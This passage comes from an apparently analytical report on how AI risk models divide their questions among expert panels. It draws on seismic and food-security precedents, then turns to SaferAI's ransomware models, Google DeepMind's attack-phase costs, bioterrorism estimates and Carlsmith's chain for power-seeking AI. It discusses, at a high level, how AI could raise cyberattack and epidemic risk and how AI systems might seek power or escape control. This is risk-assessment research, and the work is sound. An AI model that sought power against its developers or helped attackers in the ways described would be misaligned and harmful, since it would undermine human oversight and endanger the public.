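Some quantities could plausibly have been assigned to either panel. Kappa, a measure of how strongly the ground removes high-frequency shaking, depends on the site, but the ground-motion experts took responsibility for it. When they revised it in 2012, the project had to recalculate the soil response. The ground-motion experts had specified a range of values for each site, but to keep the soil calculations simple, the project used a single average. The soil experts judged that the revision hadn't changed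 their results significantly, so the simplification probably did little harm.

At the Gösgen plant, the soil panel considered a 28-meter soil profile and a 560-meter one that included weathered rock. Kappa already accounted for the energy lost in the weathered rock, so the project set that loss to zero in the soil model. But for the deeper profile, the project still counted the amplification from the weathered rock twice, once in each panel's calculations. This makes the estimated shaking slightly too strong, which Renault and colleagues accept as a small error on the cautious side.

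The refinement roughly halved the uncertainty in the estimated high-frequency shaking at the surface. The ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile fell from nearly 6 to about 3. Only part of this reduction, if any, can be due to the better boundary, because the project also had new data and ground-motion equations that suited Switzerland better. Uncertainty about the soil grew for the rarest shaking because different ways of measuring it gave conflicting results.

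A well-defined boundary also lets someone replace one panel's work without starting again. For its *Hybrid Model* (2016), the Swiss regulator ENSI kept the refinement project's ground-motion and soil models but replaced its earthquake-source model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service. This works only if both source models describe an earthquake in terms that the ground-motion model can use. The refinement project had held workshops on such matters, including how to measure the distance between an earthquake and a plant. On a long fault, the nearest point can be many kilometers closer to the plant than the point where the slip began.

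### Giving shared variables to one panel

The food-security system is younger and much less complete. Its designers wanted to help British local councils compare policies for households that can't reliably afford enough food. Council officers said the outcomes they cared about, besides cost, were education, health and social unrest. The designers then worked backward, asking what directly affects each outcome, then what affects those causes, until they had enough detail. They aimed to keep only features that might help distinguish good policies from bad ones. If people strongly disagreed about whether one variable affects another, the designers initially assumed that it does, unless most thought the effect was weak.

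*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* groups the 16 nodes of its network into nine panels. Many of the panels match bodies that already make forecasts, such as the Met Office, Britain's weather service.

| Panel | What it delivers in the trial version | Panels it depends on in the trial version |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Income left after living expenses | Employment, tax and benefits; cost of living |
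| Food costs | Prices of nine groups of food | Food supply; oil and energy |
| Employment, tax and benefits | Unemployment, borrowing, tax, benefits | Demography; economy |
| Cost of living | Housing and general living costs | Food costs; oil and energy |
| Food supply | Food production and imports | Economy |
| Oil and energy | Fuel and energy prices | Economy |
| Demography | Part-time work among ill or disabled people | None |
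| Weather | Days of frost | None |
| Economy | Gross domestic product | None |

In the full design, each panel would deliver its summaries for every policy under consideration. Oil and weather have their own panels because, as Smith and colleagues point out, both affect food production, transport and people's ability to reach shops. Flooding would also need its own panel, since it can ruin crops and block the roads that carry food. When one panel's output doesn't match what the next panel needs, the designers may have to build a small model to translate between them.

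The designers assumed a plausible model for each panel, rather than getting numbers from real panels, and fitted it to public data from 2008 to 2018. They left out social unrest because they had no data on it. On a scale where lower is better, doing nothing scored 0.24, a 25% rise in food costs 0.28, and a 25% fall 0.21. These scores show that the calculation runs, but they are little evidence of how well nine real panels would work together.

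The trial version also omits a link that the design includes. In the design, the food-supply panel relies on the weather panel, but no other equation in the trial version uses the days of frost, so a series of terrible winters would not change food prices. This kind of fault is easy to miss, but a modeler can catch it by changing each panel's answer in turn and checking that the final result changes.

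### What an AI risk modeler can borrow

The observable-quantities rule is probably the easiest to transfer. An AI risk model may express uplift as a factor that multiplies a node's value, but no penetration tester has observed such a factor. A tester could instead estimate in how many of 100 described attacks the criminals would obtain administrator rights within three days, first without the AI system and then with it. If she says 30 and 42 (invented figures), the modeler derives an uplift factor of 1.4. A model that adds percentage points instead of multiplying could use the same answers. If nobody had yet used the system in an attack, her answers would still be conjecture, even though they concern something measurable.

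A repair much like the Swiss one is possible in the ransomware example. Small firms differ in how well they protect themselves. If the testers and the insurers both widen their ranges to cover these differences, the model may count them twice. The modeler can instead ask both panels about the same few described firms and specify separately how common each kind is. The modeler can also follow the precedent of plant damage states and tell the insurers which of a few outcomes occurred, instead of only that the attack succeeded.

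The disciplines transfer less well to AI risk. Earthquake specialists had shared databases, units and established equations, and they still needed years to agree on who was responsible for which parts of the model. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure an AI system's ability to help a criminal, or on which profession should judge it. Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, give sparse data as one reason to ask experts, but that alone doesn't mean there are established expert communities to divide the questions among.

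The systems that an AI risk model describes are also less stable. The rock under Gösgen will be much the same in twenty years, so a careful description of it stays useful. AI developers release new systems every few months, and criminals and defenders change their methods in response. An interface that suits one system could leave out what matters most about the next. Food prices and policies change too, but the food-security designers could at least fit their equations to a decade of yearly figures.

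Few AI projects could carry out the same procedure. The joint nuclear study had 68 experts on its eight shared panels, and they faced 1,920 questions. The Swiss refinement involved 25 key experts and produced a main report of more than 3,000 pages, plus 435 technical notes. An AI modeler with a dozen experts and a few months would have to limit the procedure to one or two boundaries.

These projects recorded flaws that specialists found only after comparing their work with that of specialists on other parts of the model, so a modeler who can't pay for that comparison has a good reason to divide the model into fewer parts. None of the projects was designed to test whether dividing the model gave a more accurate answer than asking a mixed panel for the total, and severe reactor accidents and strong Swiss earthquakes are too rare to show which method is more accurate.

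## SaferAI's cyber risk models: how far they split and who answered

SaferAI published nine cyber risk models in December 2025. Like the nuclear industry, it asked experts for the numbers, but unlike the industry, it did not divide the questions among disciplines. It split each attack into many steps, yet the same nine cybersecurity experts estimated every factor of the ransomware model, from the number of criminal groups to the cost of recovery. For the other eight models, SaferAI used a language model in place of experts.

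### Narrowing the scenario

To decide which attacks to model, the modelers started with lists of kinds of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations by Murray and colleagues' count. They kept nine, favoring attacks that have been common and dropping implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They rank attackers by "operational capacity", using a scale from the research organization RAND that runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a top-priority operation by a leading state.

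The model of ransomware against smaller firms covers OC3 groups, which have about ten members and $1 million. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees. The criminals get in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, then steal and encrypt the data. Such a precise scenario helps the experts picture the same attack, but it also requires an estimate of how many groups fit it, which Murray and colleagues made in stages.

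| Assumption | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Criminals or groups that rent ransomware from its developers | 700 |
| About a third are groups of around ten people | 200 |
| 40% attack firms of this size | 80 |
| 40% both steal and encrypt data | 32 |
| 29% get in through a software flaw | about 10 |

The experts saw the result as a single node, with a best guess of 10 groups and a range from 1 to 40. The modelers got the ends of that range by setting several assumptions all low or all high. If the errors in those assumptions are independent, the true value is less likely to fall outside the range than the modelers intended. A threat-intelligence analyst could probably improve several of the assumptions, while a penetration tester would have little to say about most of them.

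### When to stop splitting

Most of the general reasons for and against fine nodes at the start of this report come from Murray and colleagues. They use those reasons to decide when a modeler should stop splitting. The modeler should continue until an expert can estimate each step and the model captures the different ways AI could affect it, but stop earlier if choosing the sub-steps would add more error than it removes. They expect this mainly where there is data on how often a step succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

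They also leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, steps that would fail only for a reason already counted elsewhere, and steps whose outcome would change the path the attack takes.

The rules refer to "an expert" without saying from which field. A modeler could follow them and still end up with a panel whose members can each say something about every step, but none of whom knows all the steps well. The rule about added error is also hard to apply, because the modeler can measure that error only by asking the question both ways and learning the true answer.

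For the steps, the modelers used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as initial access or privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), and many techniques for achieving each one. The modelers considered drawing a full tree of possible attacks on one typical network but decided against it. A single network can't represent the variety of real ones, data at that level of detail are sparse, and the experts would have faced too many questions.

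The modelers include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes set the success rate of reconnaissance, the search for suitable victims, to 100%, because an attack on a firm begins only after the criminals have found it. If AI improves that search, the improvement has to appear in other nodes, such as the number of attempts or the chance that a deceptive email works, so the experts who judge those nodes must remember to include it.

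Murray and colleagues apply four rules when deciding whether to divide a tactic into techniques.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI relevance | Divide the tactic if measures of AI capability differ meaningfully between its techniques |
| Core techniques only | Add only the techniques that are essential to the scenario |
| Good estimation | Keep the tactic whole if it is very uncertain how the attacker would proceed |
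| Potential bottleneck | Keep the tactic whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it |

The bottleneck rule follows from simple arithmetic. If a step already succeeds 95% of the time, even a perfect AI system can raise the whole attack's chance of success by only about 5% by improving that step. For a similar reason, the modelers didn't ask how AI would change any step that succeeds at least 85% of the time without it. Leaving out one such step misses an increase of at most 18%, but leaving out three could miss an increase of up to 63%, so the omissions matter more in longer attacks.

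### Why a state's way in stays coarse

The rule on good estimation keeps initial access as one question when the attacker is a state (OC4 or OC5). Outsiders often don't know how such attackers get in, and the methods vary widely. A list of techniques would overrepresent the methods that investigators have detected. An expert can still judge from past cases whether a leading state would eventually get into a weapons manufacturer's network.

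Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modeler lists two independent techniques that work 30% and 20% of the time, which together give a 44% chance of getting in. If an expert who considers every possible method says 90%, the leak term would have to be 0.82, and the two listed techniques would explain little of the result. SaferAI's models set all leak terms to zero for simplicity, so with this list the model would give 44%, an error that keeping the question coarse avoids.

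The written scenarios partly undo this advantage. In both infrastructure scenarios, the state attacker enters through an unpublished flaw in a VPN, software that lets staff connect from outside. An expert who took the description literally would judge only that route.

### One panel for ten factors

The nodes follow the stages of an attack, with no attempt to match them to disciplines. The ransomware experts had to estimate ten factors. The right-hand column lists the communities probably best placed to judge each one, based on the assumptions in the earlier ransomware table, extended to cover ransom payments.

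| Factor | Community probably best placed |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | Threat-intelligence analysts |
| Attempts per group per year | None clearly |
| Initial access | Penetration testers |
| Execution (running the criminals' code) | Penetration testers |
| Privilege escalation | Penetration testers |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | Penetration testers |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | Incident responders |
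| Whether the victim pays | Ransom negotiators, insurers |
| Size of the ransom | Ransom negotiators, insurers |
| Cost of recovery | Insurers, loss economists |

The same nine people estimated all ten. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 cybersecurity experts with an established record in the field or experience of similar studies. With five levels of AI capability and four numbers per answer, each expert had to supply 200 numbers, along with written reasons, in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

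Murray and colleagues kept one group of experts throughout because estimating some factors helps people estimate others. In the discussion, for example, some experts argued that recovery costs more when criminals get further through the network, because they leave more to repair. Some gave encryption success rates near 100% for the strongest AI systems, because an attacker who has completed the earlier steps usually knows the network well. An insurer asked only about costs might not have considered how far the attackers got.

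The panel also noticed that differences in skill among OC3 groups could affect more than one step of an attack. When discussing both execution and lateral movement, experts suggested that AI would help the weaker groups more than the stronger ones. Someone pointed out that ransomware operators give the better-defended targets to the more skilled groups. The scenario fixes attackers at the OC3 level, but the model has no node for differences in skill within that level, so each expert had to allow for them separately in each answer.

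Money and time were also reasons to use a single panel. SaferAI puts this one scenario at $10,000 and eight weeks. If people accepted at the same rate as these nine, SaferAI would have to approach about 72 to fill three panels of five. Insurers and analysts who also understand AI might be even harder to recruit than cybersecurity experts.

SaferAI ran a small check on whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. It gave one cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The best guess for execution had been raised from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The one for privilege escalation had been raised from 70% to 90%, and he said only that the estimates felt a little high. The one for collecting the victim's data had been cut from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he didn't expect this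 step to be much of an obstacle.

Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. The evidence is thin, because there was only one reviewer and he knew that some values might be false. All three changes also concerned steps of an attack, so the check doesn't show whether a cybersecurity expert would notice a wrong number of criminal groups or a wrong recovery cost.

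### Wider disagreement on quantities

The nine experts disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about how it would change probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

We'd expect this pattern if cybersecurity experts know the steps of an attack better than they know criminal markets or recovery costs. But Murray and colleagues point out that the scales alone could produce it, because a probability can't exceed 100% and a quantity has no such limit. Suppose one expert thinks AI will make criminals 1.5 times as effective and another thinks six times. Starting from 10 groups, they would answer 15 and 60, a fourfold difference. Starting from a 60% chance of initial access, they would answer 90% and the maximum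 of 100%, a difference of only 10 percentage points.

The study can't separate the two explanations because the quantities are unbounded and also mostly lie outside the technical work of breaking into networks, while most of the probabilities are bounded and technical. If insurers had also answered the damage questions and agreed more closely than the cybersecurity experts did, that would have suggested that the cybersecurity experts lacked the relevant expertise. Test questions with known answers would be better, because the insurers might have agreed on a wrong figure.

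Comparing only the probabilities removes the difference in scale, but the result is mixed. The experts disagreed about whether the victim pays more than about most other probabilities, and it is the one furthest from technical work. That disagreement may come from the test, because many experts said it was hard to judge payment from a test of technical skill. They also disagreed widely about lateral movement, which penetration testers should know well.

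Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure a third as high as the value without AI, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were quite confident in estimates far from the average. They may still have been right, because the group as a whole could have been wrong.

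### Simulated experts for the other eight models

SaferAI didn't have the resources to repeat the study eight times, so it prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different experts. Their profiles described a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, but no insurer or economist. Each simulated expert answered in a single round, because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. One human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

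On the ransomware model, the simulated and human experts' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some places more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same language model with different instructions.

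In two of the eight models, total risk oddly falls when attackers use the AI systems of late 2025. One covers espionage by a leading state and the other ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that mismatched ranges also caused the drop. The human modelers had given wide, lopsided ranges for the values without AI, while the language model often gave narrow, symmetrical ones for the values with AI.

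For quantities, the models use a distribution with the mean

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6,

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the best guess. Take a best guess of 10 groups with limits of 1 and 40. The mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but sets the limits at 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. The expected number of groups has dropped by about a quarter, although nobody has changed their best guess. If four factors all dropped this way, the total would fall by 70%.

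### A benchmark score as the interface

The models have one boundary between disciplines, which separates AI evaluators from cybersecurity experts. The interface variable is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The evaluators report which tasks a system can solve, and the cybersecurity experts then work from the hardest one it solves more than nine times out of ten.

SaferAI considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the modelers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modelers had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking. They link each factor to only one benchmark. They generally use Cybench for steps that involve cryptography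 or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems.

A benchmark score is unlikely to meet the condition for a sound boundary, because real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the modelers came from an OpenAI system that found the flaws in five of 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

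The experts were therefore judging an imaginary system that can't solve three of the five tasks the real one solved. The experts also hadn't been asked about task 14, so the modelers substituted the hardest of the easier tasks the experts had been asked about. The modelers give that task's rank as 13 in their explanation but 16 in their list of chosen tasks. If 16 is right, they should have used an easier task.

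Some steps have little to do with either benchmark, since neither tests whether a system can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. Even for initial access, the experts thought some of the harder BountyBench tasks were less relevant than an easier one about web servers. Their estimates of uplift rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. That could mean BountyBench is more informative about attacks, or just that its five chosen tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

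Linking each factor to both benchmarks would give the experts a fuller description of the system, but with five levels on each benchmark, they would have to judge 25 combinations per factor instead of five. For the ransomware model, that would mean 250 sets of estimates per round instead of 50.

The risk models' "state of the art" also dates from October 2025, and AI developers have released much more capable systems since then. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic gave it in 2025. On BountyBench, the best published score for finding flaws was 12.5%, and Murray and colleagues suspected that it already understated the best systems because nobody had posted results for newer ones. The experts' answers still cover higher scores, up to a system that solves nearly everything. But once several systems reach that level, the benchmark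 can't distinguish them, even if one is far more useful to criminals. SaferAI is working to add other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and reports of real incidents.

### Recombining the answers

The experts judged each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this gives the same total as conditioning on all the earlier steps, because an attack fails if any step fails. That is true if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. But they also say that attackers may use tactics in a different order, or use the same one more than once.

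In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, the true chance of passing all three steps was 0.147. If the third panel considers everyone who could pass the second step, whether or not they passed the first, it answers 0.65 instead of 0.86. The product is then 0.26 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.11, which is a quarter too low. Telling the experts in the question that the attackers have completed all the earlier steps would fix this.

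The model also treats each step as either a success or a failure. If criminals get in but leave traces, the model counts the step as a success and does not account for their being easier to catch later. When attackers use a tactic repeatedly, the experts must give a single probability that covers every occasion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the model simple but makes the question harder for the experts to answer.

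The models omit other links between their main factors. For example, the number of groups doesn't depend on the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues say that more criminals would probably try an attack that works more often. They left such links out for simplicity but mention ways to represent them.

SaferAI's simulation preserves the links between one person's answers. In each run, it picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's answers, so if someone thinks AI will help criminals at every stage, their high values stay together. This is possible only because the same people answered every question. The method also combines each person's answers before averaging across people, the order that Baker and Olaleye found less accurate.

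One expert can have a large effect under this method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of the nine expect AI to double the total damage by raising each of four factors by 19%, and the ninth expects each factor to triple. The ninth expert's total becomes 81 times as large, and the average multiplier across all nine is 10.8. Averaging each factor first would give about 3.7. In the real study, the average of the human experts' results was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated totals, so a minority of very high results must have pulled it up. The study can't show whether those results came from exaggeration or from a risk that the others missed.

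### Asking for the final harm

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has objected to the whole approach of calculating a risk estimate from a fixed set of narrow answers. He thinks cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if the modeler described a new AI system in detail and asked them directly for the yearly damage. The experts could still explain their reasoning or build rough models of their own, which would help others check the estimate.

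He mainly argues that such a calculation leaves out factors that could change the result many times over. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will launch more of them. If losses grow, firms will spend more on defense and governments may step in. The easiest victims will already have been attacked, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. An expert asked about total damage can take all of this into account. SaferAI's models hold defenses constant, so they leave out several of these effects.

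SaferAI replies that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and that a group agrees on them more easily. It also cites the older experiments on decomposition, but concedes that recombining the answers may undo the benefit of asking narrow questions. That concession matters because Henrion and colleagues' participants also found the parts easier, yet splitting the questions didn't make their answers more accurate.

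Roger considers easier agreement a bad reason to split a model. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modeler's structure hides that disagreement. SaferAI answers that the experts may just be imagining different attacks, which a narrow question prevents. It accepts that averaging over different imagined attacks might be useful, since nobody knows which kind will happen, and says it hasn't tested this.

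SaferAI's better argument is that defenders can use a detailed model to see where attacks fail. In the ransomware model, attackers without AI failed more often at privilege escalation than at lateral movement, but attackers with the AI systems of late 2025 failed more often at lateral movement. Asking directly about damage would not have revealed this. But a model can be useful for comparing steps and still give an inaccurate total, so this doesn't answer Roger's claim about accuracy.

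Neither side has compared the two methods on the same experts, or checked either against later damage from real attacks. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to correct its detailed models, but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts. At least part of the comparison would take little extra work, since the nine experts already gave 50 sets of estimates in each round, and asking for the total at five levels of capability would add only five. The modelers could then show each expert the total implied by their detailed answers alongside their direct estimate, and ask which they believe and why.

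SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. The cyber method starts with an estimate of how much harm attackers do without AI, and there is no such baseline for loss of control.

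## Other AI risk models, from three-term chains to forecasts of the final harm

SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, all estimated by one panel of cybersecurity experts. Other AI risk models range from a single question about the final harm to chains that follow a whole attack. We can compare them by their number of nodes, who estimated each node, whether the divisions follow disciplines, and the modelers' stated reasons. Most modelers explain why they split a pathway into steps, but hardly any explain why they chose the people who estimated those steps.

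### Broad bands and costly phases

The shortest chain has three nodes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer it as a simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse).

The number of steps varies with the pathway. A risk model may need only a few steps for a technical failure that does immediate damage, and more for harm that spreads through institutions.

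The method comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, the assessor writes scenarios and estimates how severe and how likely they are. The likelihood scale has nine broad bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues say that splitting a scenario produces manageable questions, and that bands avoid false precision about events that have never happened.

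Broad bands limit what a modeler can gain from adding steps. If an assessor can place each step only within a tenfold band, the product of three steps could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The extremes of that range are unlikely if the true values fall independently and evenly within their bands on a log scale, but the typical miss would still be about threefold, or about fivefold with six steps. Wisakanto and colleagues accept some imprecision so that they can cover many risks, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

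One person can carry out the whole assessment, though Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team. If the team's estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasoning, and the final assessment uses the highest estimate that remains. This guards against underestimating the risk but can lead to overestimating it. If five people each typically miss by a factor of three, independently and in either direction, the highest of their five answers will typically be about 3.6 times too high. Discussion may reduce that error. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs expertise in several fields, but it has no rule for assigning steps to people by field.

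A modeler may instead divide a pathway to find the steps that require the most resources from an attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, does this using a standard description of a cyberattack in seven phases. Ten of Google's offensive-security experts, who attack systems to test them, studied thirteen major attacks from 2010 onward.

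Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much in direct expenses a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert then reviewed the estimates or compared them with their own. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labor at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

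| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the means of attack) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |

These nodes are costs, so they add up instead of multiplying. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with these average shares would still cost 64% as much as before. The averages also depend heavily on which attacks the experts studied. Excluding the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020 lowers the share for the last phase from 17.6% to 11.0%.

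The result of the 10% rule depends on how finely the phases are divided. If someone divided weaponization into four equal parts, each would take about 9% of the resources, and none would count as a bottleneck, although the attacker's work would be the same. A modeler who uses such a rule should define the phases before anyone estimates the resources each one takes.

Rodriguez and colleagues split attacks into phases to simplify the estimates and to show defenders where to intervene. The seven phases follow the order of an attack and end when the attackers achieve their objective, so one discipline can plausibly judge them all. The model does not estimate the victim's losses, which would divide the work between security experts and insurers.

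### Biological risk in six quantities and in one

Models of biological risk can't stay within one discipline so easily. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the yearly risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model combines six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
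- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first four have separate values for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. Each AI scenario therefore needs 14 numbers.

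Righetti chose the values himself after interviewing a range of biology and biosecurity experts, studying past attacks and comparable events, and using data from a forecasting survey. He did not divide these questions among virologists, terrorism researchers, police and epidemiologists, though a modeler plausibly could. He says that a quantitative model can show which premises experts disagree about, and he cites earlier advice to keep such models simple so that others can follow them.

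In his main scenario, an AI system lets another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The model raises the share of capable people in all three groups. It also doubles the share who would try, except among the biologists with doctorates. It doesn't change the chance of being stopped. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

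Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the report and gave their own values for the parameters and the overall risk. Their medians were similar to his, with a yearly probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had already seen his numbers. But their answers could be used to check whether each reviewer's parameters imply the same risk as that reviewer's overall estimate. SaferAI hasn't yet made this kind of comparison.

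The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study that forecast the final harm without estimating the intermediate steps. The study asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants first gave an unconditional forecast, then forecasts for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. They also gave forecasts for scenarios with safeguards.

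Of the panel's experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone, and 17% in laboratory biology alone. The summary gives no reason for asking about the final outcome instead of the steps toward it. It reports that the forecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

The table compares estimates of yearly risk. The Institute's second figure applies if AI matches the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments.

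| Estimate | Form of the question | Without the AI capability | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Six quantities | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
| Median of Righetti's reviewers | Six quantities and an overall judgment | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | One outcome | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |

The detailed model and the direct question gave broadly similar answers. We'd expect the Institute's figures to be higher, because its question covered epidemics caused by anyone, while Righetti's model covers only lone attackers and very small groups. The comparison is still loose, because the AI capabilities differed and Righetti also worked on the full study, which Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) published under the same title.

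Direct answers can be hard to interpret. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test, but at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. It isn't obvious why a good test result would be more worrying than widespread success in the laboratory. The difference may be noise, since the medians are close. If it's real, we can't tell from the medians whether the experts thought the test measured a broader skill, doubted that non-experts would misuse the virus, or had another reason.

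The conditional questions separated the danger of a capability from its timing. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That mistake about timing doesn't by itself invalidate the experts' estimate of what would follow. However, the experts had to suppose that AI would reach this level by early 2026, which most of them thought unlikely. Some may have imagined that AI had advanced faster in every respect, and so included the danger from other capabilities in their answer. A modeler can reduce this problem by stating what else the expert should hold fixed.

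Conditions also let the study compare safeguards without modeling how they work. Experts considered the scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. They then supposed that AI companies blocked jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Their median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the level without the AI capability.

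### Six premises about losing control

The best-known chain for loss of control comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their developers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

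| Premise, in short | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 21% |
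| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He set out the premises separately so that readers could see where they disagreed with him. The divisions follow the steps of the argument. Carlsmith estimated the probability of all six premises himself, although a modeler could ask machine-learning researchers about the first, economists about the second and political scientists about the fifth.

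His reviewers did the same, and their totals ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%, with a median of about 9%. A few left the table incomplete because they were reluctant to accept his way of dividing the argument. A fixed chain leaves out people who reject its structure, even though they may have an opinion about the final harm, and an average of the results doesn't show that they are missing.

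Superforecasters who later worked through Carlsmith's premises arrived at a much lower overall probability than he did. Superforecasters also give low probabilities when asked directly about the final harm. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median expert. Extinction is a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's catastrophe, which also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

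The two groups agreed on many nearer-term forecasts about AI and still disagreed about the danger after long discussion. Part of their disagreement may not be about any particular premise. A forecaster can distrust a long abstract argument without finding a specific fault in it, because such arguments have often failed in unexpected ways. If that is why people disagree, finer nodes won't reveal it, and may even force forecasters to express a general doubt as a low probability for some premise they don't especially doubt.

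### Experts who don't agree on the question

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew a large network of the hypotheses behind debates about advanced AI and planned to ask experts about them. But experts used important terms differently or rejected them, which is a problem even before anyone estimates a probability. If two people mean different things by "human-level AI", the average of their dates for its arrival is of little use to the modeler.

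One of the project's examples was whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge. These are trained AI systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended. Researchers disagree about what counts as one. People who aren't already worried about the problem may not know the term well enough to answer, so the modeler hears mainly from people who are worried. A separate panel for this node would have the same bias, because most people who know the term take the danger seriously.

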